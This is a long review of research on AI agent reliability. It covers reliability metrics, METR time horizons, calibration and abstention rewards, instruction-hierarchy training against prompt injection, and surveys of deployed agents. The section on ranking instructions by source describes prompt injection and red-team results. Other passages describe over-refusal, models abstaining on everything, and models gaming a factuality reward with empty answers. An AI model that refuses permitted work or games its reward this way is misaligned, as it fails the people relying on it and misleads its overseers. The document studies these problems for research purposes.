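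Model C illustrates a drawback of their advice. It is no more accurate than A, but its confidence separates most of its right answers from its wrong ones. Deferral depends on this separation, called discrimination, yet RMS calibration error gives A and C the same perfect score. Using that metric alone would filter out discrimination along with accuracy.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

The models in that study answered questions, whereas Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents. The models were all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They were tested on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second set came from τ-bench, which originally had 50 airline tasks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used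 the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made a fifth of the tool calls fail, and changed the formats of dates, field names and responses. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups, all scored from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

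*Consistency* has four metrics. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task across the five runs. The second metric compares how often the agent used each kind of action in different runs, and the third compares the order of its actions. The fourth measures how much the agent's cost, time and number of calls varied between runs.

*Robustness* has three metrics, one each for faults, changed formats and reworded instructions. Each compares accuracy under the change with ordinary accuracy, and none can exceed 1:

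$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\; 1\right)$$

*Predictability* also has three. For calibration, the researchers sort runs into bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

where bin b holds n_b of the N runs, with mean success rate ȳ_b and mean confidence c̄_b. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The third metric is 1 minus the Brier score, and it alone represents predictability in the overall figure.

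*Safety* here means only that failures do limited damage. Its two metrics are the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules and how mild any violations were. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves safety out because an average would hide a catastrophic failure that happens only once in a hundred times.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the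 newest models were worse than older ones. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when a request was reworded.

In November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, covered the same 15 models as the paper. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker did not include models released in the second half of the year. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

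The team also corrected two problems in its earlier results. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero if its five runs disagreed at all. Under the new formula, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a file they could access or on websites that hosted copies of the test. According to the Princeton team, the general trend held after these corrections.

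### Reliability and accuracy in the same 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions as independent of raw capability. That is true of the definitions, since a weak agent can in principle be very reliable within its limits. It does not follow that the scores of real agents are unrelated to capability. Princeton's leaderboard gives all the scores, so one can apply Ren and colleagues' rank correlation to them, with accuracy in place of the capability score:

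| Metric | Range among the 15 agents | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier-based predictability | 0.43–0.84 | 90% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 88% |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 85% |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67–0.99 | 84% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 57% |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 42% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76–0.96 | 15% |

Fifteen agents from three companies are a small sample. The figures of 84% and above are clearly different from zero, but the 42% for discrimination may not be.

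More accurate agents tend to have higher overall reliability. This rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gains, so reliability can still lag behind accuracy. Accuracy runs from 17% to 80% across these agents, while the range for overall reliability is less than a third as wide. Some of the lag comes from the scoring scale. Nearly every agent already scores above 0.84 for robustness, which makes up a third of the total, so the total has little room to rise.

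Among the six most accurate agents, the relationship between accuracy and reliability almost disappears. Their success rates range from 66.5% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability scores are all between 0.84 and 0.87. The most reliable of the six ranks fourth in accuracy.

The improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so it can become better calibrated just by getting more tasks right. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.36 for calibration, which would mean an average confidence of about 81%. The most accurate one succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.80, which would mean an average confidence close to 100%. If both agents are overconfident in this way, the second agent's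 better calibration comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

The most accurate agent's other scores support this reading. It scores 0.81 for predictability and 0.54 for discrimination, tied for the lowest discrimination of the 15 agents. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy and a discrimination of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Although the most accurate agent ranks third in overall reliability, its confidence scores would give a shop almost no help in deciding which refunds to check.

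This probably explains much of the difference between the 85% for calibration here and the 20.1% in Ren and colleagues' study. Agents that rate themselves after a task tend to give high numbers however well they did, and Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent on τ-bench. But accuracy can't fully explain calibration, because another agent on the leaderboard is less accurate, at 74.6%, and scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination, the best of the 15 on both. The way its developer trained it must have made the difference. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately optimised for calibration, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to confirm this.

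### Where the agent study could be wrong

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their study. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tested each agent with a single scaffold, although other scaffolds might produce a quite different reliability profile. They used a language model to judge whether agents broke rules. They also ran the models at zero temperature where they could, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Agents that need some randomness to perform at their best may be less consistent in practice than these scores suggest.

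Their choice of metrics is also debatable. Consistency is good when an agent issues refunds, but not when it is supposed to come up with ideas. Agents can also score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard has the fifth-highest score on this metric, 0.80, because it fails at most tasks every time. Rewarding this makes some sense for deployment, since an owner can stop giving an agent tasks it always fails. But it also means the score can fall when a model improves. Most users would call it progress if an agent that used to fail a task in all five runs now succeeded in two, yet its score on that task would drop from 1 to 0.04.

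The small number of airline tasks is another limitation. If the 26 tasks are treated as a sample of airline work, a success rate of about 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and running each task five times does little to reduce it. Differences of a few hundredths between two agents' scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents differ.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

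METR's measurements combine capability and reliability in another way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. An agent attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate as a function of how long the task takes a human expert. With t for the human time and T₅₀ for the 50% horizon, the curve is

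$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Setting the left side to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$T_{80} = T_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

A steeper curve (larger β) brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates, so on this measure reliability has roughly kept pace with capability.

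METR's chart showed time horizons doubling every four months before its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added tasks that take people far longer and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, and for o3 as 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons grew across three models from 2025, from 3.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

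Three models are too few to establish a trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. The three models' 80% horizons fall in this range, where a slight change in success rate moves a horizon of 20 or 25 minutes a long way.

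Other uncertainties affect the length of horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for error in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. So its measurements only cover success rates well below what a bank or an airline would want before removing human checks.

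A horizon also doesn't measure consistency, even at 80%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks must be at least 0.67, although its average success rate is close to one half. The gap between its 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes largely from some tasks being much harder for it than others of the same length. An agent could behave identically on every run and still have an 80% horizon far below its 50% one. If GPT-5 knew which third of the tasks it always fails, a user could give it the others with much more confidence than either horizon suggests. Discrimination scores are meant to measure whether agents know this.

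METR's tasks have clear goals that a program can check, which probably makes agents look more dependable than they are on other kinds of tasks. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success to pursue. The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those that models had designed for them. This fits the difference between τ-bench, where reliability improved with accuracy, and the more open-ended GAIA, where it barely improved.

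Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those for work inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. But even a large error in these ratios would leave a big gap between clean tasks and ordinary work at the same success rate.

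### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between Ren and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues comes from differences in what they measured. The first study is often read as showing that much safety work is capability work under another name, and the second as showing that capability and reliability have diverged. The tests that correlated highly with capability in 2024 mostly rewarded right answers. In Rabanser and colleagues' agent study, the metrics that have improved most, calibration and compliance, also follow accuracy closely, while consistency and discrimination, which have stagnated, follow it much less. METR's horizons rise at both success rates because both horizons depend mainly on how many tasks an agent can do at all.

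The remaining difference is that scores on reworded questions correlated with capability in 2024, but robustness to rewording hardly does among the 15 agents. This is probably because Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the reworded questions by the agent's ordinary accuracy, which removes a stronger model's initial advantage, while AdvGLUE counts right answers to the altered questions. Anyone who wanted to use such correlations as a legal test would first have to settle scoring choices like this, because they can determine the result.

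These correlations don't show how a particular technique affects a particular model. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better. AI developers tend to give their newest models both more computing power and more reliability training, so reliability and capability could rise together even if the reliability training added nothing to capability.

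The Brier score, for example, had the highest correlation in the 2024 study, but it can improve without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 90% confident. Its Brier score is 0.33. If its developer rescales its confidence to 60%, the score improves by more than a quarter, to 0.24, although the model gives exactly the same answers as before. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but they object to using it to compare different models.

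A low correlation doesn't show that a technique improves reliability without improving capability, either. Discrimination correlates only weakly with accuracy across the 15 agents, but a developer might still improve it by training the model to reason for longer, which would also help the model solve harder problems. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others and that their accuracy had improved even more. Training can also make reliability and capability diverge. In the 2024 study, chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which had only been pretrained.

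A high correlation between reliability and capability can be a reason to allow reliability research under a treaty. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on problems where progress correlates highly with capability, because larger models will solve them anyway. That advice assumes that models keep getting larger. If a treaty stopped their growth, reliability would no longer improve through scale, and further gains would have to come from research aimed at reliability itself.

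## Experiments: what reliability methods change in a model

Experiments that train copies of the same model with and without a reliability method can isolate the method's effect, which correlations across models cannot do. Most of the models in these experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best models, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their magnitude.

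### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers teach models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from its score. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

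$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer given with full confidence scores 1, and a wrong one scores −1. A wrong answer given with 20% confidence scores −0.04.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving that answer.

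Other penalties would not have this second property. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, lacks the property even when right answers earn a point. An answer given with 50% confidence and an even chance of being right would then average 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would score 0. With the Brier penalty and a point for right answers, the same 50% answer averages 0.25.

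Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which made the answers less certain. They tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets. In the table, lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better.

| Questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
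|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Similar | Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar | Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar | Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | Reward with Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Comparing the two trained versions isolates the effect of the Brier term. On similar questions, the term lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and removed nine-tenths of the calibration error. The model trained with it was still 22 points more accurate than the untrained model, because the same training run also rewarded right answers. A developer who adds a Brier term to such a run is therefore training for both capability and reliability.

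The method that improved reliability also lengthened the average answer from 92 tokens to 249, because the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, answers averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was still only 0.09. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of such analysis. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

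A discrimination of 0.69 is also modest. In the earlier deferral example, a discrimination of 0.89 corresponds to flags that caught nine of ten errors, and 0.72 corresponds to flags that caught only six, at which point the company earned nothing. This model's scores would probably not have been good enough to justify deploying that agent.

Better confidence scores can also raise accuracy. When the model answered each question several times, weighting its answers by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

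### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to score declining to answer above a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues had proposed this kind of scoring for tests. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried penalties of up to 20, which raises that threshold to about 95%.

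The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If abstentions score higher than wrong answers but lower than right ones, they become more likely when the rest of the group is wrong and less likely when the rest is right. The ordinary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the model never learns from it to prefer abstaining.

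Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with documents to consult. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% incorrectly, which is about 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

Such rewards can also teach a model to abstain on everything, which *KARL* (2026) describes as an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model soon learns to always abstain. All responses in a group then receive the same score, and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off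 between accuracy and hallucination. Raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 in the three-way scheme would raise the threshold for answering from 50% to 75%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, measured the effect on general capability most thoroughly. They started with Qwen3-8B, which had already finished its ordinary training. For each answer, a program retrieved relevant web pages and a larger model checked the answer for contradictions with those pages. The answer earned a reward of 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earned 1. To keep the model from always giving that answer, a second term in the training objective penalised it for drifting far from its original behaviour.

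| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, abstention allowed | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Average of ten capability tests | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| PopQA (obscure facts), forced to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 87.2 | 85.2 |

When the model wrote biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, almost entirely because it included fewer false ones. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's accuracy did not fall when it was forced to guess, so it had not lost knowledge.

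This is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce hallucination without making a model more capable. The evidence that the method does not reduce capability is weaker, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any capability score fell by more than 10%. When the penalty for drifting was too weak, the model earned its reward by giving short, uninformative answers. Replacing the all-or-nothing factuality score with a graded one cut the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, from 54.7 to 42.2.

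### Ranking instructions by source

An agent reads its operator's rules, its user's requests, and the web pages, emails and files it opens. An attacker can plant instructions in those pages, emails and files, which is called prompt injection. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by how far the model should trust them, and trained a model to follow it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's later version, which ranks system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, then tool results.

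The rule takes the sources in that order. Let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy source i and $B_{i-1}$ the responses that the more trusted sources still allow. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if they have a response in common}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a shop tells its agent never to refund more than $500 without a supervisor. The agent can write in French if a customer asks, but it can't agree to a demand for an immediate $600 refund. It should also ignore any instruction that conflicts with the shop's rules in a file attached to the conversation.

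Training this behaviour is difficult because a model can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. They kept the tasks very simple, such as including a certain word in the answer, so that failures would reflect poor ranking of instructions rather than a lack of skill. Short programs graded the answers. During training, a second model wrote conflicting messages, tested them on the model being trained and revised them, so the attacks became harder as that model got better at resisting them.

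The results for GPT-5-Mini were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, another test of such attacks | 88% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 93% | 94% |
| Chat answers rated better than o1's | 71% | 66% |
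| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model remains vulnerable to prompt injection despite its perfect score on the internal test, which used attacks fixed in advance. The human attackers, 127 paid workers competing for bounties, could adapt their attempts to the model's answers, and they succeeded in more than a tenth of their assignments. Adding a monitor that checked each answer for violations reduced this to 7.1%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate also climbed gradually.

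The main drawback was slightly worse conversation. Over-refusal would have been a larger one if the training set had not included harmless requests. When the researchers left these out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, although the researchers had mixed in some capability tasks to prevent losses. Resistance to attack improved while general capability stayed the same, so the gain is almost purely deployment-enabling. An owner has more reason to let this model read strangers' emails, but it can't solve harder problems than before. This also supports the distinction drawn earlier about self-driving cars.

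### Splitting a task and voting on each step

A scaffold can improve reliability without any training. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

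The scaffold, called MAKER, makes a fresh call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, since both are signs of confusion. It keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by k votes.

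To see why this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. A run of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k contains some number a of wrong votes and a + k right ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a run that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The probabilities of the two runs are

$$p^{a+k}(1-p)^a \quad\text{and}\quad p^{a}(1-p)^{a+k}$$

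The second is always $((1-p)/p)^k$ times the first, whatever a is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total chances of a wrong and a right decision, so

$$P(\text{right decision}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99% accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake is then 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes the longest feasible task about 99 times as long. A lead of four takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, so the extra computation is small compared with the gain.

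This works cheaply only if the scaffold votes on single steps. If each call made 1,000 moves, the scaffold would need several calls to return the same correct list, and few lists would be correct. At 99% accuracy per move, voting on whole lists would cost more than ten thousand times as much as voting on each move, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and a required lead of three. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using more than three million calls. The underlying model was unchanged, but the system could complete a task thousands of times longer. The result therefore counts as a large increase in what the whole system can do, although each call does something easy.

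The method may not do as well on open-ended work. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The steps were all alike, and the model could choose each move from the current position alone. Votes counted as agreeing only if they matched exactly. Two good paragraphs of a legal brief would almost never match, so another model would have to judge whether they agree, and that model could be wrong.

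Voting also fails where the model is usually wrong. If each vote is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right decision to 23%. A refund agent that misreads its policy will probably misread it in the same way on every call, and the votes will make the error look well supported. The puzzle showed mild signs of this problem. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and before strict filtering, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

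*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a mathematical theory of how networks of agents correct errors. The theory does not cover general debate between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from having models split up long multiplications themselves, but they leave open which important tasks can be split this finely.

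### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Most agents learn long tasks through reinforcement learning on whole attempts. The model works through many turns, a program checks the final result, and training reinforces everything the model did in the successful attempts. *KLong* (2026) reports that a full task can take more than 12 hours in training, so it starts with short time limits and lengthens them in stages. Short tasks may not be an adequate substitute. *h1* (2025) separates skill at a single step from keeping track over many steps, and assumes that training on shorter tasks can't improve the second.

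In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning lets agents do new things or only makes them more dependable. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents, then tested it on 100 questions of each type, with 64 attempts per question. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, single-attempt success fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, while the number of questions solved at least once rose from 77 to 81. Taken at face value, training expanded what the model could do but made it slightly less reliable.

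The evidence for that reading is weak. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and an imbalance at least that large in either direction would occur 22% of the time by chance. On mathematics problems that the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

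Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger gains and investigated where they came from. They trained Qwen3 models on four kinds of task and varied how many turns the agents could take. They also tried setting a random turn limit for each training problem and telling the model that limit. The table gives pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

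| Task | Turns allowed | Untrained | Ordinary training | Random turn limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | All | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Grid navigation | A quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Programming | All | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Programming | A quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Function calls | All | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Function calls | A quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
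| Database queries | All | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| Database queries | A quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |

Ordinary training helped on every task when the agent had all its turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of navigation situations. After the researchers planted an error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model then completed 38.5% of the programming tasks with planted errors, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

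In the earlier model of errors and recovery, ordinary training seems to have raised the share of mistakes that the agent repairs while leaving its accuracy per step unchanged or slightly lower. Reliability and capability rise together because recovering from mistakes helps agents complete long tasks. But this kind of reliability is of little use when mistakes are hard to undo, such as sending money to the wrong account. Random turn limits are more promising for such work because they leave less room for repairs during training, and they largely prevented the decline in the quality of single actions.

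Pass@8 can't show whether an agent has become consistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) comes closer to measuring consistency in command-line agents. Tripling the length of the recorded attempts used for training increased the number of tasks solved at least once from 24 to 29 and the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111. Even longer recordings mainly made fragile successes repeatable and didn't increase the number of tasks solved. The same training method can apparently help an agent solve more tasks at one stage and make it more consistent at the next.

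Training on long tasks can also weaken a model's knowledge of its limits, so some reliability research repairs damage caused by capability training. According to *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), this training leads models to make needless tool calls and makes them worse at recognizing when they already know the answer. The proposed remedy, which has the model attempt each training question both with and without tools, cut tool calls by 18% and raised average accuracy by 1.85 points. Damani and colleagues found similar damage after training with ordinary rewards on single questions, where models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

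### What each method changes

"Unclear" in the table means that these experiments give no direct evidence either way.

| Method | Ceiling | Average success rate | Consistency | Knowledge of limits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term in the reward | Unclear | Little change compared with ordinary training | Unclear | Much better | Up to 2.7 times as much text per answer |
| Rewards for abstaining or avoiding false claims | Little change on capability tests | Fewer right answers when abstention is allowed | Unclear | Better | Risk of abstaining on everything or giving empty answers |
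| Ranking instructions by source | No change in science or mathematics | Higher when instructions conflict | Follows rules more dependably under attack | Unclear | Less popular chat answers; over-refusal without countermeasures |
| Splitting and voting | Much higher for long tasks that split into easy steps | Higher if single votes are usually right | Higher under the same condition | Close votes can reveal difficult steps | Several calls per step; someone must supply the strategy |
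| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Probably higher | Higher with enough turns in most tests | Better recovery from errors; mixed results for single actions | Sometimes worse | Slow training, extra tool calls, weaker results with few turns |

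## Field data and surveys: does unreliability hold back deployment?

Some training methods make a model more honest about its limits, or more faithful to its operator's rules, without making it much more capable. These methods will lead to more autonomy only if unreliability is why companies have limited their agents' autonomy, which is premise 2 of the argument for restricting reliability work. Adoption figures alone can't settle whether this premise is true, because it concerns autonomous use, and a company can use an agent heavily while a person still reads everything it produces.

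### How companies limit their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied agents that companies had already deployed. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and 60 of the 86 said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of those 60, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

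The developers chose these step limits even though agents can run for longer, as research prototypes ran for substantially more steps than agents in production. Teams said they set the limits because agents plan differently from one run to the next, but also because some problems are complex and long runs are slow. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It decides only how to carry out each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) with automatic tests before any change went live.

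This is good evidence that developers limit agents' autonomy to make them more reliable. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tests models in simulated workplaces, cites the same survey and argues that the models' remaining weaknesses help explain developers' caution.

The best-known finding from the survey, that reliability is the top challenge in developing agents, is less secure. It comes from 29 people who ranked five categories of difficulty, 11 of whom (37.9%) put "Core Technical Performance" first. With so few answers, the share among similar developers could plausibly be from 23% to 56%. The category also covers scalability, response time and computing resources, so a developer whose agent was dependable but slow might have chosen it too. But resistance to attack belongs to a different category, "System Integration and Validation", so some worries about reliability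 went uncounted. Five people put compliance and user trust first, and only one chose transparency and governance, which includes liability for an agent's decisions.

The ranking also doesn't directly test premise 2, because Pan and colleagues asked what makes an agent hard to build or run. A developer might answer quite differently if asked what stops the company from removing its human reviewers. Most respondents came through events at Berkeley and the researchers' professional networks. Engineers notice technical faults more readily than a legal department's veto, which probably inflates the share for technical problems. Limiting the analysis to deployed systems has the opposite effect, because it leaves out any company that found agents too unreliable to deploy.

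The interviews are more informative. Seven teams relied on expert review because their tests didn't cover enough of what the agent might do. Five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex. For five, old software and existing security or compliance rules limited what the agent could do. The most common of these problems is a lack of evidence about reliability rather than unreliability itself. Three-quarters of the teams had no set of test cases with known answers. An AI agent used in insurance may make mistakes that come to light only months later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval. Its owner might be unable to tell whether it is already good enough to work alone. If it is, better testing could lead to more autonomy with no change in the agent.

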